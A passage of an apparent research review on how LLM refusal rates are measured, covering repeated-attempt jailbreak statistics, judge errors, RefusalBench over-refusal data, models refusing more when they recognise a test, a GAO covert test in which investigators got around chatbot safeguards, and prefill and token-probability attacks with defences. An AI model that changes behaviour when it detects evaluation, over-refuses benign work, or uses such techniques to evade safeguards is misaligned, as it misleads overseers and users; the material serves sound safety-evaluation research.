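Under this model, every request eventually produces a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests has a harm probability of exactly zero:

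$$\text{success rate after } K \text{ tries} \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The success rate then levels off at $1 - \pi$. Softmax alone never gives a probability of zero, but truncation during decoding could, as could a safeguard classifier that blocks the request every time. In practice, a tester can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a billion.

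Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that survival does not follow a fixed power law at all. Biroli's trap model comes from the physics of glass, where particles sit in traps and occasionally have enough energy to get out. A refusal is the trap, and each request has a barrier of height $E$ that the model must cross to give a harmful answer:

$$p = e^{-E}$$

In the full model, part of the barrier is fixed for each request and part changes with each rewording. After averaging over rewordings, the barrier heights of different requests roughly follow a normal distribution. Requests with very high barriers, and therefore very small harm probabilities, are then rarer than under any Beta distribution. As the number of tries grows, fewer such requests remain to slow the decline.

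The two models can be told apart by the local exponent, the slope of the survival curve when both axes are logarithmic:

$$\nu(K) = -\frac{d \log S(K)}{d \log K}$$

In the Beta model it settles at $\alpha$. In the trap model it keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $K$.

Biroli tested 400 AdvBench requests, with up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each and one answer per version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the power-law exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000 when Granite Guardian, a small safety classifier, judged the answers. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65. A power law with a fixed exponent doesn't fit either set of results.

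Biroli fitted the trap and Beta models to the first 100 tries and predicted survival up to 10,000. With Granite's labels, the trap model's predictions for two Qwen models were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta model's were off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. If the exponent keeps rising, a power law fitted to early tries will overestimate how many requests survive and so underestimate the risk. Feng and colleagues found that their own predictions also underestimated the risk more often than they overestimated it.

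The Beta model is still useful over shorter ranges. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. On a second set of 200 requests, every method was accurate under the two stricter sets of labels. Under those labels, 86 and 135 of the requests never produced a harmful answer. Neither study tested plain repetition, because each try used a new attack prompt or an altered version of the request. The formula for $S(K)$ also applies to plain repetition, but the spread of harm probabilities may differ.

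Earlier researchers reported that survival switches from a power law to an exponential decline after many tries. Biroli attributes the switch to the limited number of requests. Once nearly all of them have produced a harmful answer, the curve depends on the hardest one, and survival for a single request always declines exponentially. Among random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later in the larger ones, which supports this explanation.

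### How judge errors build up

A judge makes a fresh decision about every answer, so its mistakes accumulate too. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, the chance that it flags a completely harmless request at least once in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - f)^K$$

If a grader mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers and its errors are independent, a tester who tries each request 100 times would report a harmful answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model had refused every time. Nguyen and colleagues found this kind of inflation with their word list when they repeated each request 100 times.

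Missed harmful answers distort this measure less, because the judge has another chance to flag the request with each new harmful answer. If a request has a harm probability of 1% per try and the judge catches only a fifth of harmful answers, it would flag the request in 18% of tests with 100 tries and 63% of tests with 500. More tries make up for low recall if the misses are random, but they worsen the effect of a high false-positive rate.

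Biroli checked both kinds of error by labelling 500 of the smaller Qwen model's answers by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave even part of the requested content. Biroli left out 37 unclear cases.

| Who flags the answer | Share of answers flagged | Flags that were right | Requests with no flag in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 of 400 |
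| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 5 of 400 |
| Both | 0.12% | 88% | 39 of 400 |

Granite eventually flagged an answer to every request as harmful, but for the 20 hardest requests almost all of its flags were wrong. Biroli read 97 answers to these requests that only Granite had flagged, and two were harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, so with enough tries it would flag at least one answer to each. The apparent switch to an exponential decline after about 100 tries with Granite's labels therefore reflects Granite's errors on the hardest requests more than the chat model's behaviour.

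Requiring both judges to agree reduces wrong flags, but not enough at this scale. Both judges flagged 5,092 of the four million answers. If 12% of those flags were wrong, that would be roughly 600 wrong flags, or about 1.5 per request. If they were spread at random, about four in five requests would have at least one.

The judges may also have missed most of the harm. Of 96 answers that both had passed, three were harmful. At that rate, the 3.8 million answers in that group would include about 120,000 harmful ones, around four times as many as the judges caught between them. This estimate is based on only three harmful answers, and its 95% interval is roughly 40,000 to 340,000. So the 39 requests without a flag may not be safe, and a request flagged once in 10,000 tries may never have produced a harmful answer. To find out, someone has to read the flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

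## When can refusal rates be compared?

A model with a refusal rate of 95% is not necessarily safer than one with a rate of 90%, because the two rates may come from tests that measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates, and their argument applies equally to refusal rates.

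Every measured rate estimates an underlying quantity, called an estimand. For example, the share of 400 sampled requests that a model refuses is an estimate of the share it would refuse among all requests of that kind. The first condition for comparing two rates, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare their estimands. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its estimand accurately.

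### A medical analogy

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a trial that randomly assigns patients to a standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment and 65% of those on the new one are alive. These survival rates are facts about the patients in the trial. Saying that future patients would also do better on the new treatment is an inference, and a statistical test can check whether chance could explain the difference. Calling the new treatment superior is a further judgment, because survival rates don't measure side effects or cost.

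"Model A refused more of these requests" describes a test result. "Model A refuses more harmful requests" is an inference from that result, and "model A is safer" also assumes that refusal is a good indicator of safety.

Suppose the researchers instead compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one. If both treatments kept 75% of patients alive each year, the survival rates would be 56% and 42%, even though the treatments were equally good. No reasonable medical researcher would make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues found similar ones in AI safety research.

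### One answer compared with 392

One of their cases comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. One attack, GCG, adds machine-generated text to the request. The other, covered in the next section, leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for varied decoding, and concluded that varied decoding was more effective.

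For GCG, however, they collected one answer per request. For varied decoding they collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. If $p$ is the harm probability of a request under an attack, and the 49 settings are treated as alike, the two estimands are roughly

$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \alpha_{392} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1-p)^{392}\right]$$

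where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests. A request with a harm probability of 1% adds 0.01 to the first average and 0.98 to the second. An attack that worked about once in 180 tries on every request would reach 89% with 392 tries, although it would be far weaker than GCG on any single try.

So the two percentages can't show whether GCG was the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison. GCG produces 500 successive versions of each request, so a tester could collect answers to 392 of them and count a success if any answer was harmful.

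Success rates measured with different numbers of tries can still be compared in one direction, because extra tries can only raise a success rate if the judge is accurate. If the attack with 392 tries had succeeded on fewer requests than the attack with one, it would also have been weaker with the same number of tries. The same reasoning applies to models, whose ranking can otherwise change with the number of tries.

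### Why confidence intervals don't help

A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary if the tester repeated the same procedure on a new sample of requests. With 100 requests per attack, the 95% margins would be about 9 percentage points either side of 31% and 6 points either side of 89%. The gap is clearly too large to be due to chance, but the different numbers of tries might explain it.

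The total error in a rate has two parts:

$$\text{rate} - \text{target} = (\text{rate} - \text{estimand}) + (\text{estimand} - \text{target})$$

The target is the quantity the reader wants to know, such as how often an attack works on a single try. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, not the gap between what the test measures and the target. With 10,000 requests, the margins of error on both refusal rates would shrink to less than one percentage point, but that gap would be as large as before, so the comparison would look more certain without being more informative.

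Refusal rates with matching estimands still can't be compared if a test measures one of them badly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model can look unsafe on such a set because it helps with acceptable requests. The judge errors described earlier, which differ between models, are another failure of measurement validity.

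### RefusalBench

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) asked whether refusal rates rank models correctly on biological research. They built 141 requests in 47 sets of three. Each set describes the same protein-design task with three different targets. The benign target is a harmless human protein, and the borderline target comes from a dangerous pathogen, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an organism under especially strict controls. Differences in refusal within a set should therefore come from the target.

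In May 2026 the researchers sent every request five times to each of 19 models, with the same one-line system prompt, and three other language models labelled the responses. These are the results for seven of the models, several of which have since been replaced by newer versions:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
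| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.013 |

Youden's J is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones scores 1.

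Kimi K2.6 has the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models but barely distinguishes between the targets. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. This rise is weak evidence of improved safety, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, and 21 of the 23 requests that only the newer model usually refused were benign. Weidener and colleagues therefore conclude that refusal rate misranks models.

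Their own ranking depends on the assumption that models should refuse the dual-use requests. These requests have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful as a treatment. The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate research purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of them. Replacing the dual-use requests with these 15 raises Gemini's J from 0.132 to 0.922, second only to Grok's 0.970.

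J also gives equal weight to wrongly refusing and wrongly helping, unlike the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which puts more weight on refusals. Grok failed to refuse about 18% of dual-use requests, while Opus 4.6 refused them all. Someone mainly worried about biological weapons could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 despite its lower J.

Refusal rates also depend on how refusal is defined. Grok and Gemini each complied fully with 16.2% of dual-use requests, but Grok refused most of the others, whereas Gemini gave partial help with 64.3%. The two models would look equally safe if only full compliance counted as a failure. The paper's methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers as refusals, while its results count direct and indirect refusals. GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use refusal rate is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the second.

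### Refusals by the filter and by the model

Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of benign requests, compared with 12.9% for the other providers' models. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's service as a whole, which may combine the model's own refusals with filtering before or after it answers.

On the 15 explicitly harmful requests, a content filter produced all of the Anthropic refusals. In the main test, the judges gave safety policy as the reason for 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, or 99.8%. The researchers regard this as consistent with a filter that returns a few standard messages, but refusals from a model trained to cite policy whenever it declines would get the same label. The researchers did not count filter blocks and model refusals separately, so the 99.8% cannot be taken as the filter's share of refusals.

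The researchers also tried four other system prompts on 36 of the requests. The two Anthropic models in this test still refused every borderline and dual-use request, which is consistent with a filter that ignores the system prompt. The three models from other companies had each refused less than 1% of requests in the main test, but their refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points between these system prompts. Their low rates in the main test may be due as much to that test's system prompt as to the models.

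A confidence interval also depends on what researchers treat as the sample. In the same analysis, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were an estimated 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for task and risk level. The 95% interval is 15 to 30 when accounting for similarities between answers to the same request, but 6 to 78 when accounting for similarities between answers from the same model. The wider interval is more appropriate for a claim about providers because the thousands of responses came from only 18 models.

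### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also distort measured refusal rates. If a model refuses more when it recognises a test, its measured rate will be higher than its rate in ordinary use.

The size of this error depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much it then changes. Let $R$ be the refusal rate in use, $q$ the share of test requests that the model recognises as a test, and $d$ the increase in refusal when it does. The measured rate is then

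$$R + qd$$

If $d$ is 14 percentage points, a model that recognises 90% of test requests gains 12.6 points, while one that recognises 10% gains 1.4. Their measured refusal rates would differ by about 11 points even if the two models behaved identically in use.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how refusal changes when models are told about a test. They gave 199 harmful and 200 benign requests to four chat models with downloadable weights, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Every request appeared in five versions. The baseline, which they call the deployment cue, contained only a standard sentence telling the model it was a helpful assistant. The other four added a note about monitoring or testing. Each model gave one greedy answer to each version in each language, for a total of 47,880 responses. A language model then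 labelled the responses without seeing the note.

| Note added to the request | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Responses are logged and reviewed by a safety team | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
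| A plain statement says this is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The plain statement made every model refuse more harmful requests in every language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 model-language combinations. Monitoring alone had a much smaller effect. Mentioning a safety team added 4.6 points to the effect of logging, even though that note never used the words "test" or "evaluation".

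The plain statement raised refusal of harmful requests by 14.4 points on average in the Indian languages and by 10.6 in English. Refusal rates in the Indian languages then matched those in English, so without the statement they must have been about four points lower. A tester who made the purpose obvious could therefore conclude that the models were equally cautious in all six languages and miss a gap that affects ordinary users. The statement also made the models less useful in the Indian languages, where refusal of benign requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3%, compared with a rise of only 1.1 points in English.

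The study measures something close to $d$, but not $q$, because the researchers told the models about the test instead of checking whether the models noticed it. A note about a safety evaluation may also hint that the model should be strict, so the effect could be smaller when a model works out for itself that it is being tested. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being evaluated had little effect on their behaviour.

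The models were also fairly small, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the two that could reason step by step had that mode turned off. The labels were least reliable in Telugu, where the judge and a native speaker agreed with a kappa of only 0.56, compared with at least 0.85 in the other Indian languages. The results show that a refusal rate can depend on obvious signs of a test, but they don't give testers a correction to apply to other models.

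### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested four of the most used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. According to its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, GAO asked two of them for help with a bomb attack and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

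All four services produced information that GAO judged could feasibly be used to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It found that the information was not new, but the services had assembled it into plans in hours rather than weeks or months.

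ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned the services to the two scenarios at random and tested each once. GAO did not disclose which service produced which plan. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

These tests are strong evidence that determined people could get dangerous help from all four services in spring 2026. One verified success disproves a claim that a safeguard always works. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming (testing by simulated attack) from their criticism when its purpose is to find examples of failure rather than measure a rate.

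The tests give very weak estimates of how often the services fail. One failure in one test puts the 95% lower limit on a service's chance of failing at just 5%, because a service with that chance would still fail one test in 20. Pooling the four failures raises the limit to 47%, because $0.47^4$ is about 0.05, but only if the four services had the same chance of failing and the two scenarios were equally hard. Neither limit applies to other tasks or to attackers with different skills.

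The tests also can't rank the services, since all four had the same outcome and they faced different scenarios. They don't give a refusal rate either, because GAO measured whether a persistent investigator could complete a task, while a refusal rate measures how a model responds to a set of separate requests. A service that refused 99 prompts and answered the hundredth could have failed GAO's test in the same way as one that refused only one prompt.

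### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, check that complying with the requests would really be harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. Taken together with the other problems in measuring refusal, this means that a report should state:

- the exact model version, the test date, and whether the tester used a hosted service or downloaded weights
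- which safeguard classifiers were on, and how the tester counted blocked and rerouted requests
- the system prompt, decoding settings and languages
- where the requests came from, how many there were in each category, and why it would be harmful to comply with them
- any attack used, and the skill and time available to the attackers
- the number of tries per request, and whether the rate is an average over tries or the share of requests with at least one success
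- how the tester classified partial help, indirect refusals and empty responses
- the judge, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample from each model and attack
- the refusal rate on harmless requests that cover the same subjects
- whether the requests or system prompt revealed that this was a test
- the margin of error, and whether it reflects the choice of requests, repeated tries, or the choice of models

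Testers should also publish the individual responses and labels where it is safe to do so. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a mismatch is often impossible to correct afterwards without these records, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not enough. With the records, another researcher could apply a different definition of refusal to both models, or count only the first answer to each request, and calculate two rates that measure the same thing.

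## Do refusals hold when decoding is changed?

For models with downloadable weights, whether refusals hold depends on what the user changes. Raising the temperature makes recent models drop a modest share of their refusals. Editing both the token probabilities and the opening of the answer has made small models give harmful answers to about nine in ten requests. Users mostly can't make these changes to the newest hosted models, so to get past a refusal they have to reword or repeat the request.

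Adversarial decoding can involve changing sampling settings such as temperature and truncation, writing the first words of the answer and having the model continue from there, or running software that edits the token probabilities before the model picks each token. Unlike changing the temperature, editing the probabilities can change which token ranks first.

### Sampling settings

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,650 requests, about half of which it should refuse, and used greedy decoding to find which ones it refused. They then sampled ten answers to each request at each of three temperatures. At the highest temperature, 91.9% of the answers to refused requests were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models. Depending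 on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests got at least one coherent answer that did not refuse.

Some of these lost refusals were to harmless requests, so answering them was an improvement. Incoherent answers also count as lost refusals in the 91.9% figure. Incoherence used to limit what anyone could gain from a high temperature, but Howard and colleagues point out that newer truncation methods keep the text readable.

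Even ordinary sampling can reduce refusals. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) compared three decoding rules on three older models and averaged the results. One of its test sets, ToxicChat, consists of messages from real chatbot users.

| Requests | Decoding | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Greedy | 32.3% | 15.5% |
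| ToxicChat | Top-k | 49.5% | 11.5% |
| ToxicChat | Top-p | 42.4% | 10.5% |
| XSTest | Greedy | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| XSTest | Top-k | 13.5% | 38.0% |
| XSTest | Top-p | 16.5% | 41.1% |

Sampling made the models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. On AdvBench, where the requests are blunt, the models answered at most 1.5% under any of the three decoding rules. A tester who used only AdvBench would conclude that the decoding rule hardly matters. The labels came from a list of refusal phrases, so some requests counted as answered may have received nonsense or an indirect refusal.

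These effects are much smaller than the 89% success rate that Huang and colleagues reported for varied decoding, but their attack had 392 chances to succeed on each request.

### Token probabilities

In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) changed both the opening of the answer and the token probabilities. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to three small models and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each answer contained harmful content. The share of answers judged harmful rose from 0% to 92.6% for Llama-2-7B, from 6.2% to 89.3% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 36.2% to 94.7% for Mistral-7B.

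The Llama 2 result is the most striking because an ordinary test would have found no harmful answers. The experiment can't separate the opening's contribution to the rise from that of the edited probabilities. The judge also did not check whether the harmful content was correct, so the rates measure the failure of the safeguards and not how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

### Does a harmful answer exist?

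Experiments like these sample some answers and count the harmful ones. Lin and colleagues instead ask whether any harmful answer has a probability above a threshold for a given model, request and decoding rule. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem.

Without a threshold, the answer would be yes for almost any request, unless truncation ruled the harmful texts out. As the first section noted, the threshold depends on how probable a typical answer of the same length is. For a request $c$ and decoding rule $D$, the typical probability of the first $n$ tokens is

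$$L_n = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_D(\cdot \mid c)}\left[P_D(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c)\right]$$

where the average runs over answers with at least $n$ tokens. The threshold is a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of this:

$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \, L_n$$

Suppose a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. It can write $2^{20}$ different 20-token answers, or about a million, so each one, including the typical answer, has a probability of about one in a million. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the researchers' usual choice, a harmful answer counts if its probability is at least one ten-thousandth of the typical answer's, or about one in ten billion. The paper describes this $\varepsilon$ as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but that doesn't follow from the definition, because the fraction compares the probabilities of two exact answers, both of which are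 extremely improbable.

For the same reason, we can infer little from a yes about how likely the request is to produce a harmful answer. The result would be yes if 1% of the million answers in the example were harmful, and also if the model had a single harmful answer that appeared once in ten billion tries.

Sampling allows too many possible answers to check them all. Ten choices for each of 20 tokens give $10^{20}$ answers, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. A search program therefore has to choose which answers to check. If it finds a harmful one, anyone can read it and recalculate its probability. This confirms that sampling can produce a harmful answer, as long as the judge was right to call it harmful. If the search runs out of time without finding one, a harmful answer may still exist.

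### What the search found

Lin and colleagues ran their search program, BOA, on 128 harmful requests and eight models with downloadable weights. Each model used its default sampling settings, and each search ran for up to ten minutes. For comparison, they also drew answers at random until they had processed as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, random sampling | Requests with a harmful answer, BOA |
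|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The requests for which the search found no harmful answer can't all be counted as safe, because the search often ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, it found a harmful answer to 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and checked every answer above the threshold for only eight. For the 70B version, it found a harmful answer to 17 requests, ran out of time on 53, and checked every answer above the threshold for 58. The larger model looks safer, but the search also had fewer answers to check, because this model's refusals are shorter and it had fewer plausible tokens at each step.

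The threshold affected the search's success rate less than one might expect. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, which required a harmful answer to be at least as probable as a typical one, the search still succeeded on 12.5% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 million raised this to 31.3%.

The decoding rule made a much larger difference. For every value of $k$ tested, the search found harmful answers to more than 90% of requests under top-k sampling, compared with 24.2% under the model's default top-p setting. This is probably because top-p often leaves only tokens that begin a refusal, whereas top-k always keeps some alternatives.

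But a token can remain after truncation and still be very unlikely. The 90% is therefore the share of requests for which a harmful answer exists above the threshold, not the share that would get one on an ordinary try. The threshold may also have fallen, because typical answers are less probable when the decoding rule allows more tokens.

For 30 of the 128 requests, the search failed under the default settings but succeeded under every alternative. Lin and colleagues suspect that safety training has overfitted to the default settings. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the default truncation excluded complying tokens that training had left in place.

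Greedy tests also missed harmful answers to requests that attack programs had already rewritten. For one attack on Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 25.0% of these requests, while BOA found harmful answers to 39.1%. For another attack on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%.

All these rates depend on a small judge model, Qwen2.5-3B. Lin and colleagues chose it because BOA found harmful answers at the highest rate when using it, 70% in a trial on Llama 2, versus 52.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The trial's conditions must have differed from those of the main test, where the rate for Llama 2 was 7.0%. A judge could also produce a higher rate by wrongly flagging harmless answers.

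### Ordinary users and people with the weights

How often ordinary users would see a harmful answer depends on its probability and the number of requests. If a service received a million requests a day, each with a one in ten billion chance of producing a harmful answer, such an answer would appear about once every 27 years. The random-sampling column is a better guide to what ordinary users could see than the BOA column, though random sampling also used many tries per request.

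A person who holds the weights can search for an improbable harmful answer or change the probabilities until it is no longer improbable. In Lin and colleagues' test, this took at most ten minutes of computing time per request. Developers who release weights therefore can't rely on harmful answers being rare. They need to know whether the model can write a correct and useful harmful answer at all, and neither the search nor the harmful-response rate establishes that.

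### A change made for speed

Companies also change decoding to generate text faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the main model checks them, instead of writing every token in turn. If the draft model had weak safety training, its harmful suggestions might get into the final answer.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, found no sign of this. With strict checking at temperature zero, the main model accepts a token proposed by the draft model only if it would have chosen the same one. Of 2,859 pairs of answers written with and without a draft model, 90.7% were identical. Kadadekar attributes the other differences to rounding, and only ten pairs received different safety labels. In a tougher test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. The final text was the same as with an ordinary draft model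 in all 4,006 cases.

Switching the number format used in the calculations changed between 36% and 53% of the answers, but no safety score moved by more than three percentage points, the margin Kadadekar used. A change in decoding can therefore alter the wording of many answers without making refusals less likely.

The main comparisons used models with at most 3 billion parameters and could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 7 to 8 points for each pair of models. Kadadekar makes no claim about higher temperatures. Strict checking should preserve the main model's probabilities at those temperatures too, but some systems use looser checks to run faster.

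### Defences during decoding

Changing the decoding can also make refusals more likely. A company that runs a model for other people can use this as a defence, but it doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can decode without it.

An early example is SafeDecoding. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, trained a second copy of the model to refuse harmful requests more firmly and combined the two models' probabilities for the first two tokens of each answer. If $p$ is the original probability of a token and $p'$ its probability in the safer copy, its new weight is

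$$p + \alpha\,(p' - p)$$

Suppose a refusal token has a probability of 10% in the original model and 60% in the safer copy. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, its weight becomes $0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, so the model will probably refuse.

On Vicuna-7B, six jailbreak attacks had success rates of 40% to 100% without the defence and 0% to 9% with it. Generation took 3% to 7% longer on the two main models, and scores on a general helpfulness test fell by 1% to 5%. These attacks reworded requests and did not change decoding, so the results don't show how well the defence resists changed decoding. The defence also protects only the start of an answer, and in 31 of 250 responses the model refused and then complied.

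SafeDecoding may impair responses to harmless requests more than Xu and colleagues found. In Chiniya and colleagues' comparison, it refused 62.9% of harmless ToxicChat messages, about four times the rate for plain greedy decoding. General helpfulness tests can miss these refusals because they contain few requests that sound dangerous.

Chiniya and colleagues' defence, gradient-controlled decoding, first decides whether a request is dangerous. It calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make an accepting or a refusing answer more likely, and compares those changes with the ones for known unsafe requests. If it flags the request, it begins the answer with a refusal, whatever the sampling settings. On XSTest, it wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless requests, compared with 7.1% for an earlier detector called GradSafe. On ToxicChat, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless messages, compared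 with GradSafe's 1.6%, and missed 27.3% of harmful ones.

The low false-positive rates seem to include only the detector's mistakes. Requests that pass the detector go to the ordinary model, which can still refuse them, so the whole system should refuse at least as many harmless requests as the model alone. The check adds 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token and needs extra memory.

Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding for high temperatures. The software starts a greedy answer and returns it to the user if it begins like a refusal. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. At the highest temperature, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, and typical requests that the model didn't refuse took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. The method preserves the greedy decision even when it is wrong, so it doesn't fix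 over-refusals or stop the model from answering harmful requests that it would answer under greedy decoding.

### Training for altered probabilities

Developers can also build a defence into the weights. Rachidy and colleagues reasoned that someone who edits the token probabilities can keep suppressing refusals, so they trained models to deflect rather than refuse. A deflecting model sounds willing to help but answers a harmless question on the same subject. For instance, when asked how to steal from a museum, it describes how museums protect their collections.

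| Model | Harmful-response rate under changed decoding, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 13.1% |

An alternative that trains a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening reduced the Llama 2 rate only to 59.4%. The training method also mattered, since training Llama-3.2-3B on the same examples with DPO left the rate at 72.6%.

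Scores on short tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths barely changed. Under normal decoding, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of open refusal on harmful requests fell from 95.8% to 85.6%, but its harmful-response rate also fell, from 6.2% to zero, so it was deflecting some requests it used to refuse. Rachidy and colleagues did not test whether the models also deflect legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. Deflecting these questions could be worse than refusing them, because the user might not notice that the model had answered a different question.

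The training examples opened by sounding willing to help, much like the altered answers in the test, so the defence may work less well against other changes. Lin and colleagues tested a more general approach, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when its internal calculations are disturbed. BOA found no harmful answers from a model trained this way under the default settings, and found them for only 2.3% of requests under top-k. Neither defence helps with models that are already public, since people can keep using the original weights.

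### What hosted services let users change

Current hosted services offer few of these controls. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models restrict the sampling settings, as the first section described, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 does too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that outside users also generally can't supply the start of an answer on Opus 4.6 or any newer model. However, developers who use the API send the earlier conversation with each request and can include turns that the model never wrote. Adding such turns changes the model's input, so it is closer to adversarial prompting than to adversarial decoding.

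Anthropic tests whether refusals hold by inserting whole harmful turns in the model's voice and scoring what the model does next. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5, but less so than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Some of the tests also inserted text into the model's reasoning, which commercial users can't do, so the scores may overstate the risk from customers. They could also understate it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, warn that such tests may be less valid if a model recognises that someone else wrote its earlier messages and changes its behaviour as a result.

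Some of Anthropic's newest models also have a partial check on edited histories. The service rejects a request that changes an earlier message and also returns reasoning the model produced later in the conversation. According to Anthropic's release notes, this check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2, and by default to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1.

The temperature and truncation results could still be relevant to the older Sonnet 4.6, which accepts non-default sampling settings, but none of the experiments described here tested that model.

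## Why does refusal depend on the first words of an answer?

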